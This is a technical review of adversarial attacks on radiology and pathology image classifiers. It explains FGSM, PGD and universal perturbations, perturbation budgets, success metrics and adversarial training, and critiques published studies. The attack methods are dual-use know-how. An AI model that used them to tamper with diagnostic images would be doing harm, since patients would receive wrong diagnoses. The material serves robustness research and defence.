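# Adversarial attacks on radiology and pathology images: feasibility, detectability and transfer

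## Radiology images, pathology slides and adversarial attacks

An adversarial attack deliberately changes an AI model's input so that the model makes a mistake, while the input still means the same thing to a person. In a medical image, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over the pixels. For example, a radiologist still sees a healthy chest, but the model classifies it as diseased. NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, traces early instances to theoretical work in 1988 and spam filters in 2004. It dates the modern form to 2013, when two research groups independently found that they could compute such changes for neural networks using the gradient of an error measure.

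Radiology covers X-ray, computed tomography (CT), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) and mammography. Pathology images are scans of stained tissue on glass. The images differ much more between the two fields than the models do. Models in both fields come from the same few designs, chiefly the convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes small filters across an image, and the vision transformer (ViT), which divides the image into small squares and learns how they relate.

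### From the scanner to the model: radiology

For a chest X-ray, a tube sends radiation through the body onto a flat detector. Bone absorbs more of it than lung does, and the detector records how much arrives at each point, which gives one number per pixel and no colour. Mammography applies the same principle to a compressed breast. In CT, the tube circles the patient and a computer uses the many views to reconstruct cross-sections that stack into a volume. CT values are given in Hounsfield units (HU), a physical scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. In MRI, which uses no X-rays, a strong magnet aligns hydrogen nuclei in the body, radio pulses disturb them, and coils pick up the resulting signal. MRI brightness has no fixed unit and depends on the scanner and the pulse sequence.

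Radiology equipment commonly saves these numbers with 4,096 or more grey levels, compared with 256 in an ordinary 8-bit picture. Radiologists therefore "window" a CT scan by picking a band of values, spreading it from black to white, and letting everything outside the band turn pure black or pure white. A common soft-tissue window runs from −160 to 240 HU, while a lung window is about 1,500 HU wide. Software that prepares images for a model often applies a window too, then rescales the values to a fixed interval and shrinks the image. In *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021) reduced chest X-rays to 256 × 256 pixels before training their models. Shrinking a hospital X-ray of 2,500 × 3,000 pixels to that size would remove more than 99% of its pixels.

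The image is windowed and shrunk before it reaches the model. An attack computed on the small, rescaled array is an attack on the model's input, and it doesn't show that the same change could be stored in the hospital's file and survive the windowing and shrinking.

### From the glass slide to the model: pathology

A pathology image starts as a physical specimen. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how laboratory staff fix the tissue, dehydrate it, embed it in paraffin and cut it into sections that are typically 4–5 μm thick. They then stain the sections, most often with hematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turns nuclei blue-purple and cytoplasm pink. A scanner digitises the slide at high magnification into a whole-slide image (WSI), often more than 100,000 pixels on each side. The file holds the image at several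 resolutions so that a pathologist can zoom.

The 1,020 colorectal cancer slides in the public collection *SurGen* average 189,662 × 156,059 pixels (Myles, Um and colleagues, 2025). That is nearly 30 billion pixels for an area of about 21 by 17 millimetres, and each pixel has separate red, green and blue values.

Common image models cannot take an input of that size, so software cuts the slide into small squares, called tiles here and patches in some papers. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) used tiles of 512 × 512 pixels at 0.5 μm per pixel, each about a quarter of a millimetre wide. They discarded background and blurred tiles, shifted the colours towards a common reference because staining varies, and averaged the tile scores into one prediction per slide. Newer pipelines often pass the tiles through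 a foundation model, a large network trained on many images without task labels, whose output features serve many later tasks. In *Integrating Radiomics and Computational Pathology to Predict Early Recurrence*, for instance, such a model turns each 512 × 512 tile into a list of 768 numbers, and a second network combines the lists.

One pathology slide may yield hundreds of thousands of tiles, according to *Multimodal integration strategies for clinical application in oncology*. An attack that flips the prediction for a single tile may therefore not change the result for the patient, and a published success rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts tiles or patients.

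### What counts as an attack

Bortsova and colleagues define an adversarial attack as a manipulation that aims to preserve what the image shows, such as health or disease, but changes the model's prediction. NIST calls this an evasion attack, and it happens when the model is already in use. Tampering with the training data is a separate type of attack, which NIST calls poisoning.

Random noise does not qualify as an adversarial attack, and the reason also explains why attacks can be so small. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) start from a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of n pixel values. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the output changes by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. Random changes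 with an average of zero have an expected effect of zero, but they do not cancel perfectly. If all weights have magnitude m and each pixel moves up or down by ε at random, the output typically changes by about εm√n. For a greyscale image of 256 × 256 pixels, √n is 256, so the aligned pattern typically has about 256 times the effect of noise of the same size per pixel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold.

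A careful experiment needs a noise control. Bortsova and colleagues made one by randomly shuffling the values of each adversarial perturbation (the pattern of pixel changes that an attack adds) across the image. The shuffled version contains the same changes in different places, so if the original harms the model's performance more, the arrangement of the changes must be the cause.

Ordinary image defects can mislead a model, sometimes badly, but unlike adversarial perturbations, they are not designed to do so. *Histopathologic image–based deep learning classifier for predicting platinum-based treatment responses* lists large pen marks, tissue folds and blurring as reasons to discard slides. In radiology, patient movement and metal implants are among the main causes of defects.

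Edits made with image-generating software, which can remove a tumour from a scan or add one, are also excluded. They change the model's answer, but the model may be reading the false image correctly, and a human reader would be fooled too. Bortsova and colleagues consider such edits harder to carry out than adding bounded noise, because the forger must make them look realistic, control which structures change and often train a generator on a large dataset. They therefore think bounded noise is the more likely attack. This judgement depends on the effort required, so better image generators would weaken it.

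### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights. This is a strong assumption, but NIST studies the case because it tests a system against the worst possible adversary. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights. Some black-box attackers can query the model and use its outputs, either confidence scores or labels alone, to search for a change to the image that produces a wrong output.

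An attacker who does not query the target model needs a surrogate model that they control and have full access to. The attacker computes the perturbation on the surrogate, then submits the altered image to the target. If the target errs as well, the perturbation has transferred. Papers differ in how strictly they use "black-box". NIST reserves the term for attackers with minimal or no knowledge of the target, and uses "gray-box" for those with partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Bortsova and colleagues call all their experiments black-box, including those in which surrogate and target share both architecture and training data. Those experiments are gray-box under NIST's definitions, and they give the attacker a considerable advantage.

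An untargeted attack is meant to make a model give any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a particular wrong answer. The two are different when a model distinguishes three subtypes of kidney cancer, but they are the same when there are only two classes, such as metastasis or no metastasis in a lymph node tile, because only one wrong answer is possible.

Most attacks compute a fresh perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that causes errors on many different images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, require a pattern v with two properties:

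$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad \text{and} \qquad P\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \ne \hat{k}(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

The first keeps the size of v below a limit ξ. In the second, k̂(x) is the label that the model assigns to image x, P is the probability over images from the population of interest, and δ is the share of failures that the attacker will accept. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample images. Whenever the current pattern fails on an image, the algorithm computes the smallest change that would move that image across the model's decision boundary, adds the change to the pattern, and trims the result back to the limit. After that, attacking a new image only requires adding the pattern to it, which would suit an attacker who can alter images in transit but cannot compute a separate attack for each one.

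### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes a perturbation in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x;\theta),\, y)\big)$$

Here x is the original image as an array of pixel values, and x_adv is the attacked image. The network f has weights θ and outputs the prediction f(x; θ). The correct label is y, and L is the loss, which grows as the prediction moves away from y. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, which gives how steeply the loss would rise if that value rose slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero). The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value.

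With ε = 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, a pixel of value 120 becomes 122 if its gradient is positive and 118 if it is negative, regardless of the gradient's size. Software then clips the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes. A pixel that is already pure white or pure black can therefore change in only one direction.

FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting image for the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

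$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(t)};\theta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

The image after t steps is x⁽ᵗ⁾, and α is the step size. The projection Π_ε returns any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value. Many versions start at a random point within ε of the original image. Bortsova and colleagues used α = 0.01 and 20 steps. With ε = 0.02, two steps in the same direction take a pixel to its limit, and the other 18 let it reverse direction if changes to neighbouring pixels alter the gradient. For a targeted attack, y becomes the label the attacker wants, and the step is subtracted instead of added.

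In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) treated FGSM and PGD as ways to solve the same problem, which is to find the perturbation δ, within a set S of allowed perturbations, that maximizes the loss L(θ, x + δ, y). FGSM is a crude way to approximate that maximum, and PGD is a better one. They conjectured that an attacker who relies on gradients alone will not find much better solutions than PGD does. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. However, a model that withstands PGD could still be vulnerable to a perturbation that the search missed.

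### Why printed values of ε do not compare

The size of a perturbation budget (ε) of 0.02 depends on the scale of the pixel values. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives −1 to 1 as an example of a rescaled range, and Bortsova and colleagues also use that range. Other researchers use 0 to 1 or keep the original 0 to 255. Dividing ε by the width of the scale gives the budget as a share of the full range, and multiplying that share by 255 converts it to 8-bit grey levels.

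| Printed ε | Scale of pixel values | Share of full range | Grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 1% | 2.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 2% | 5.1 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 255 | 0.008% | 0.02 |
| 1/255 | 0 to 1 | 0.39% | 1 |
| 1/255 | −1 to 1 | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 to 255 | 3.9% | 10 |

The six budgets that Bortsova and colleagues tried, from 0.01 to 0.06, thus run from 0.5% to 3% of the range, or about 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate FGSM with an ε of 0.007, which they match to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the model converts it. That fits a scale about 2 wide, so a reader who assumed a scale of 0 to 1 would think the attack was twice as strong as it was. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues use budgets up to 1.5 × 10⁻³ in their main experiments but do not state the scale. The largest would be 0.15% of the range, or 0.38 of a grey level, on a scale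 of 0 to 1, and half as much on a scale of −1 to 1.

When ε is stated as a share of the intensity range, its size in CT depends on the window, which sets that range. One per cent of a 400-HU soft-tissue window is 4 HU, and one per cent of a 1,500-HU lung window is 15 HU. In a colour tile, the limit normally applies to the red, green and blue values separately, so each can shift by the full ε. ε limits the largest change to any value but doesn't fix the total change. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full ε, while PGD may change some pixels by less. Some papers limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, and converting that limit into ε requires knowing the number of pixels and how the change is spread over them.

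### Measures of harm and of likeness

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and below 0.5 means the ranking is inverted. Suppose two diseased images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four diseased–healthy pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. If an attack lowers the score of 0.9 to 0.5, only two pairs remain in order and the AUC falls to 0.5.

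An attack can also do damage without changing the AUC. For example, halving all four original scores would preserve their order, and so the AUC, but a clinic that flags every score above 0.5 would no longer flag anyone. AUC can be averaged in several ways when there are more than two classes. Bortsova and colleagues report the mean over classes, whereas Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues pool the class decisions into one curve and compute it per patient.

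Attack success rate is the share of images on which an attack works, but papers define success differently. Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack makes 40 of those 80 predictions wrong without changing the others. The attack has changed 40% of all predictions and 50% of the correct ones, and 60% of all predictions are now wrong. Any of these percentages might be reported as the success rate. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the share of predictions that changed and call it the fooling ratio. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe their rate as a degree of misclassification, but their stated criterion is a change in the model's prediction score. Almost any perturbation would meet that criterion if it were read literally.

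For visibility, many papers report the structural similarity index (SSIM), a computed measure of how alike two images look, with 1 for identical images. It compares small regions of the original x with the same regions of the altered version z:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,z) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_z + C_1)(2\sigma_{xz} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_z^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_z^2+C_2)}$$

The μ terms are the average brightness in each region, the σ² terms are the variance (how much brightness varies), and σ_xz is the covariance, which is high when the two regions vary together. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by values near zero. The regional values are then averaged over the image.

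The same perturbation lowers SSIM more in a smooth region than in a busy one. For example, with the usual constants, a random-looking perturbation with a standard deviation of 2.55 grey levels lowers SSIM to roughly 0.92 where the image itself varies by about 3 levels, but leaves it above 0.99 where the image varies by 30. This matters when comparing an image type that has large smooth areas with one that is crowded with nuclei. SSIM is also only a rough substitute for a clinician reading the image, because it requires the unaltered original, which the clinician does not have.

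### Three separate questions

A fair comparison of radiology and pathology needs the same attack, the same perturbation budget relative to the pixel range, the same access to the target model and the same measure of harm. Few experiments meet all of these conditions. Bortsova and colleagues came close by using the same two architectures, attacks and budgets on 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 lymph node tiles, but the X-ray models had 15 outputs, while the tile models only classified whether metastatic tissue was present.

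Whether an adversarial attack succeeds depends on the perturbation budget (ε) and the attacker's access, and for pathology also on whether the target is a tile or a whole slide. The attack may be noticed by a clinician, who has no original image to compare, or by software that inspects every pixel. A larger budget generally makes an attack more effective but also easier to notice, so success rates and visibility must be measured at the same ε. An attack may also transfer to a model with different weights, to images from another hospital, or between radiology and pathology images.

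## How small a change is enough to fool a model

Researchers have reported that an attacker with full access to a model can often change its answer for an X-ray or a pathology tile by shifting each pixel value by less than one grey level out of 255. It is less clear whether medical images are easier to attack than ordinary photographs, or whether X-rays and scans are easier to attack than images of stained tissue.

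### The claim that medical images are easier to attack

In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019; journal version 2021), Ma, Niu and colleagues argued that attacks on medical images need smaller perturbations than attacks on natural images, which are everyday photographs of things like animals and vehicles.

They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN pretrained on natural photographs from ImageNet, and retrained it on photographs of retinas and skin lesions and on chest X-rays. They used no pathology images. One X-ray model separated normal images from those showing pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A second model added a class for masses, and a third added classes for both masses and nodules, which are smaller spots.

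Each model was attacked with FGSM, PGD and two close variants of PGD. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated steps as PGD does, but starts from the original image instead of a random point near it. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses a different loss, which lowers the correct class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that remained on chest X-rays.

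| ε | Classes | No attack | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3/255 | 2 | 93.99 | 16.26 | 1.60 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 0.3/255 | 3 | 90.01 | 10.07 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 1.84 |
| 0.3/255 | 4 | 84.26 | 3.01 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1/255 | 2 | 93.99 | 1.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 3 | 90.01 | 2.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 4 | 84.26 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ma and colleagues scaled pixel values to the range −1 to 1. If ε, the limit on the change to each pixel, applies to that scale, 1/255 is half a grey level and 0.3/255 is about a seventh of one. At ε = 1/255, BIM, PGD and CW also cut accuracy on the retina and skin images to below 0.5%.

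Ma and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which attacks on models trained on ImageNet, a set of natural images, often needed an ε above 8/255. That is at least eight times what the medical attacks needed, but the ImageNet attacks were targeted at one label out of 1,000, while the medical attacks were untargeted. An untargeted attack on ImageNet could succeed with any of 999 wrong labels and should need a much smaller ε.

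The X-ray results also suggest that untargeted attacks become easier as the number of classes grows. At 0.3/255, FGSM left the two-class model with 17% of its original accuracy, the three-class model with 11% and the four-class model with 4%. CW was an exception, as it did the least damage to the three-class model. If the trend holds, ImageNet models, which have far more classes, should be very easy to attack in this way. In Goodfellow and colleagues' illustration of FGSM, a change of about one grey level did mislead an ImageNet model, but a single image does not give a success rate. Ma and colleagues report no untargeted attack on ImageNet at their own budgets, and without one the factor of eight is weak evidence about the images. Black-box experiments have also produced evidence against the claim.

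The two-class X-ray model was also a poor classifier, with an accuracy of 94% but an AUC of only 0.61. With equal numbers of normal and diseased images, 94% accuracy would guarantee an AUC of at least 0.88. One class must therefore have been much more common, and most of the model's accuracy probably came from predicting that class. A successful attack on a model that barely distinguishes the two classes is weak evidence about a model good enough for clinical use.

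### Texture and oversized networks

Ma and colleagues offer two explanations for the fragility they found, one of which is the texture of medical images. They computed saliency maps, which show how strongly the loss responds to each pixel, and noticed that some medical images had larger areas of strong response than natural images. If the model behaves linearly near the image, a larger area of steep gradients helps the attacker because more of the small pixel changes add to the effect. However, their evidence is a few example images, and they concede that natural images can have complex textures too. The gradients also depend on both the model and the image, so a saliency map cannot show which is responsible.

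They favour the explanation that networks designed for large collections of natural photographs are too big for simple medical tasks. In an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, they found much simpler responses to medical images than to photographs. They then plotted how the loss changed as they altered individual images in two directions, one taken from the target model's gradient and the other from separately trained surrogate models. The loss rose very sharply around medical images and stayed fairly flat around photographs.

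A loss that rises sharply near an image is nearly the same thing as vulnerability to a small perturbation. The plots therefore confirm that these models were fragile, but they do not show that network size was the cause. A direct test would require training networks of different sizes on the same images, but Ma and colleagues used ResNet-50 throughout.

### X-rays, CT, mammography and MRI

X-ray models trained on more data can also be fooled by very small changes. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on 191,027 chest X-rays, more than three times as many as Ma and colleagues used for their two-class model. An iterative version of FGSM significantly biased its predictions even at an ε of 0.001 or less. Han and colleagues scaled pixel values from 0 to 1, so each pixel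 changed by at most 0.1% of the range, or a quarter of a grey level.

An earlier study, *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018), tested a wider range of attacks without fixing a limit on the size of the change. It ran ten attacks on 200 chest X-rays and two CNNs. Five gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and PGD, cut accuracy from about 70% to between 0% and 1%. The software searched for the smallest change that would flip the model's classification of each image. The near-total success shows that such a change almost always existed, but not how large it was.

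An attack that altered only one pixel failed on all 200 images. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues suggest that the method works well on colour images but that a single greyscale pixel gives an attacker too little to change. They did not test any colour images for comparison.

VGG16, an older CNN, was trained separately to recognise cancer in 2,600 lung nodules on CT, 1,696 breast lesions on mammography and 4,000 brain lesions on MRI. At an ε of 0.004, PGD lowered its accuracy from 75.4% to 25.6% on CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 93.6% to 6.4% on MRI.

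Accuracy fell most on MRI, evidently because that model was more accurate to begin with and not because MRI is more fragile. If an attack reverses every answer of a two-class model, including the wrong ones, the new accuracy is 100% minus the old one. That would give 24.6%, 23.6% and 6.4% for the three image types, almost exactly the observed values, so the attack evidently reversed nearly every answer on all three.

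The same architecture and attack also allow a fairer comparison with non-medical images. At an ε of 0.004, accuracy fell from 99.1% to 99.0% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 86.1% to 71.9% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. These results support the claim of Ma and colleagues better than their own ImageNet comparison does, because that comparison mixes untargeted attacks with targeted ones.

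The datasets also differ in other ways. MNIST digits are mostly pure black and white, which makes them unusually easy to separate. MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are only 28 and 32 pixels wide, and Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implies that an aligned perturbation becomes more powerful as the number of pixels grows. If the medical images were larger, resolution could account for part of the gap. The medical pixel values were also scaled to unit variance, so we don't know what share of the full range an ε of 0.004 represents.

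### Pathology tiles

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues ran the most detailed white-box experiment on pathology slides. They trained models on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three subtypes of kidney cancer, and on slides from 191 patients to distinguish two subtypes of gastric cancer. They tested each model on 249 patients from a different hospital. They took 100 random tiles from each slide, gave every tile the label of its slide, and repeated each experiment five times. The table shows the AUC per patient under PGD.

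| ε | Kidney, ResNet | Kidney, ViT | Gastric, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.782 |
| 0.00025 | 0.919 | 0.944 | 0.380 |
| 0.00075 | 0.749 | 0.908 | 0.029 |
| 0.0015 | 0.429 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Even the largest of these budgets is below half a grey level, so rounding to whole grey levels could erase the perturbation. A perturbation of that size still completely inverted the gastric model's ranking.

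The two ResNet columns use the same stain, tile size, architecture and attack, yet the smallest budget lowered the gastric model's AUC by 0.402 and the kidney model's by only 0.041. The gastric model started from a lower AUC and had far fewer training patients, and either could explain the difference. Texture is a less likely reason, since both sets of images show H&E-stained tumour tissue.

In their abstract, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues describe ViTs as "orders of magnitude more robust" than CNNs, but the differences they measured are less than tenfold. They attacked 450 kidney tiles at an ε of 0.0015 and reported these success rates, in per cent. BiT is a CNN similar to ResNet but with more parameters and pretraining.

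| Attack | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 46.00 | 46.00 | 12.89 |
| PGD | 50.22 | 45.56 | 14.44 |
| Fast adaptive boundary | 44.44 | 56.44 | 12.00 |
| Square | 24.00 | 15.78 | 3.11 |
| AutoAttack | 48.67 | 56.89 | 13.33 |

The fast adaptive boundary attack uses gradients to look for a small change that crosses the model's decision boundary. Square is a black-box attack that changes square blocks at random positions. AutoAttack combines PGD, the fast adaptive boundary attack and Square.

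PGD succeeded 3.5 times as often on the ResNet as on the ViT. The largest such ratio in the experiment was just under ten, for the Square attack at the smallest budget. PGD reached a 14.44% success rate on the ResNet at an ε of 0.00025, but needed an ε six times as large, 0.0015, to reach the same rate on the ViT.

The ViT's advantage nearly disappeared at an ε of 0.1, where PGD succeeded on 64% of tiles for the ResNet and 61% for the ViT. It was also smaller against the sixth attack, AdvDrop, which removes fine detail instead of adding noise. AdvDrop succeeded on 56% to 69% of tiles for the ResNet and 45% to 62% for the ViT, depending on its setting. Later attacks have succeeded against pathology models built on ViTs.

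A white-box attack with a budget of 0.1, 67 times the earlier one, should succeed on almost every tile. A success rate of 64% suggests that the attack's settings limited it, in which case the models may be more fragile than the table implies.

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues examined why the ViT was more robust. Its gradients were consistently smaller than the ResNet's, and its internal representation kept the cancer subtypes further apart, both before and after an attack. Small gradients can make a gradient-based attack less effective without making the model safer. But the Square attack, which does not use gradients, also succeeded less often on the ViT, so at least part of the advantage is probably real.

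BiT partly tests the idea that oversized networks cause the vulnerability. Across the five attacks in the table and the three small budgets, BiT was more vulnerable than the ResNet in nine comparisons, less vulnerable in five and equal in one. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues take this as agreement with Ma and colleagues that bigger models are more fragile, but note that the ViT was robust despite its many parameters. Size alone evidently does not make a network fragile. Even the comparison of the two CNNs does not isolate the effect of size, because BiT also had different pretraining.

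Other pathology models have seemed far more resistant. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model* (2025) describes FGSM attacks on models that match tissue images with text descriptions. An ε of 0.01 had little effect, 0.1 lowered accuracy by up to 14% and 0.3 by up to 20%. The drops were larger in tasks with more classes. If the scales are the same, 0.01 is nearly seven times the ε at which FGSM succeeded on 46% of tiles for the ResNet. However, the experiment did not include PGD. FGSM takes a single step based on the gradient at the original image, and that gradient can be a poor guide to the best change at an ε of 0.3. The small drops are therefore weak evidence that these models are robust.

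### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is the standard way to make a model harder to attack. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the original images. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst perturbed versions that an attack can find:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

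FGSM and PGD approximately solve the problem in brackets, with no value in δ larger than ε. The expectation 𝔼 averages over training images x with labels y. In practice, software takes a batch of images, runs PGD against the current model, and updates the weights so that the model classifies the attacked images correctly. It then attacks the updated model with the next batch.

The repeated attacks make training take about ten times as long as ordinary training when PGD takes ten steps, according to *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026).

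On kidney cancer, adversarial training at an ε of 0.0015 raised the ResNet's AUC under the strongest of the three small attacks from 0.429 to 0.932, while its AUC on unmodified slides fell from 0.960 to 0.954. The trained ResNet did better under that attack than the ViT without this training, which scored 0.827. Training helped the ViT less, raising its AUC under the strongest attack to 0.906 and slightly lowering it under the weakest. On gastric cancer, training raised the ResNet's AUC under attack from 0.000 to only 0.595, and its AUC on unmodified slides fell from 0.782 to 0.754.

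Adversarial training mostly protected against attacks like those used in the training. PGD at an ε of 0.1 succeeded on 72% of tiles for the adversarially trained ResNet, compared with 64% for the ResNet without that training. Adversarial training also didn't protect the ResNet against AdvDrop, which succeeded as often as before at one setting and more often at the other two.

In experiments with VGG16 on radiology images, making attacked images half of every training batch raised accuracy under attack by up to 43 percentage points on CT, 36 on mammograms and 73 on MRI. The benefit shrank as the attacker was allowed to change the image more. Training on attacks with too small a change gave little protection, but too large a change kept the model from learning the task.

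The loss of accuracy on unmodified images appears to depend on the amount of training data. Han and colleagues found a clear drop in AUC on 3,081 knee MRI slices and 6,691 small CT images of the lung, but a much smaller one on 191,027 X-rays. They then used dual batch normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network using statistics from the training images, and the dual version keeps separate layers for original and attacked images. With this method, their models did not differ significantly from ordinary models on unmodified images in any of the three datasets.

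Han and colleagues could have missed a modest loss of performance, because they counted only p-values below 0.001 as significant and their X-ray test set contained just 202 images. Their network also behaves normally with one set of layers and resists attacks with the other, and a hospital does not know in advance which set an incoming image needs. In pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that dual batch normalisation gave no more protection than ordinary adversarial training.

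### Experiments with both image types

Mouton and colleagues trained the same CNN from scratch on five datasets from MedMNIST, a public collection of very small medical images. They shrank all images to 32 × 32 pixels. PathMNIST contains tiles of colorectal tissue in nine classes, and PneumoniaMNIST contains chest X-rays with or without pneumonia.

Researchers tested whether models rely on patterns that predict the label well but break under tiny changes. They used PGD at an ε of 4/255 to alter each correctly classified training image until the model assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary images with wrong labels. For example, a tile of normal tissue might carry the label "tumour", and the only systematic link between the tile and that label is the faint pattern that PGD added. They then trained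 a fresh model on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

The new model reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 59% on PathMNIST, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing would give 50%. Fragile patterns therefore carry real information in both image types. A model trained only for accuracy will use any pattern that helps, including those an attacker can easily reverse. This could explain adversarial vulnerability even without unusual texture or an oversized network.

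At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the balanced accuracy of every ordinarily trained model to about zero, so the image types cannot be ranked. Differences appeared only after adversarial training at the same budget. The last column of the table shows the accuracy above guessing under attack divided by the accuracy above guessing without an attack.

| Dataset | Image type | Classes | Accuracy without attack (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
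|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Tissue tiles | 9 | 76.08 | 57.45 | 71% |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-ray | 2 | 83.68 | 73.85 | 71% |
| OrganSMNIST | CT | 11 | 73.71 | 67.88 | 91% |
| BreastMNIST | Ultrasound | 2 | 74.75 | 64.79 | 60% |

Under attack, the pathology model's accuracy is 16 points lower than the X-ray model's. It was already 8 points lower without an attack, and the pathology model had nine classes to choose from. With an adjustment for the number of classes, both models kept the same share of their accuracy above chance. The adjustment is rough, because an attack can push accuracy below chance, but it shows that the raw 16-point gap is weak evidence of a difference between tissue images and X-rays. The spread among the three radiology datasets is wider than any gap between them and PathMNIST.

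Adversarial training also lowered balanced accuracy on unmodified PathMNIST images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on images with ordinary defects such as blur, noise and compression. A laboratory whose slides vary in quality might accept that trade-off even if it never expected an attack.

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) found a similar spread with a defence that adds random noise inside the network. Under PGD, the defended model scored 90.5% on tuberculosis X-rays, 54.3% on mammograms, 45.7% on PathMNIST and 44.2% on OrganAMNIST, a CT dataset with 11 classes. PathMNIST and OrganAMNIST scores were also within 3 points of each other for each of the six other defences tested. These two datasets had the most classes and the lowest scores, although one contains tissue images and the other CT scans. AutoAttack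 did less damage than PGD on all four datasets, even though it is normally the stronger attack. The random noise may have interfered with the attacks, so the absolute scores could be too high.

Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, attacked chest X-rays and breast tissue images with a method that needs no access to the model. The method describes each image as a sum of mathematical patterns called moments, in which low orders carry the broad structure and high orders carry fine detail. It discards the high orders and rebuilds the image from the rest. Keeping fewer orders lowers the model's accuracy further but also degrades the image more visibly.

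How much more vulnerable X-rays appear than tissue images depends on which measure of change is held equal. When the altered images had an SSIM of about 0.82, the moment-based attack lowered the accuracy of five CNNs by an average of 51 percentage points on X-rays and 10 points on tissue. When FGSM perturbations had the same ε of 0.03, the average losses were 8.6 and 7.5 points. SSIM responds differently to smooth and busy images, so an equal SSIM does not mean that the X-rays and tissue images were changed by the same amount.

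The test sets also differed. Maliamanis and colleagues used 365 X-rays of 299 × 299 pixels in three classes, but only 60 tissue images of 2,048 × 1,536 pixels in four classes, so a single tissue image shifts the result by 1.7 percentage points. They computed the FGSM and PGD perturbations on an unrelated dataset, so none of these results measures how small a white-box change can be and still fool a model.

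Adding moment-altered images to the training set of one CNN improved its accuracy from 85% to 88% on unmodified tissue and from 63% to 90% under FGSM at 0.03. The original training set had only 280 images, so part of the benefit may have come from more varied data.

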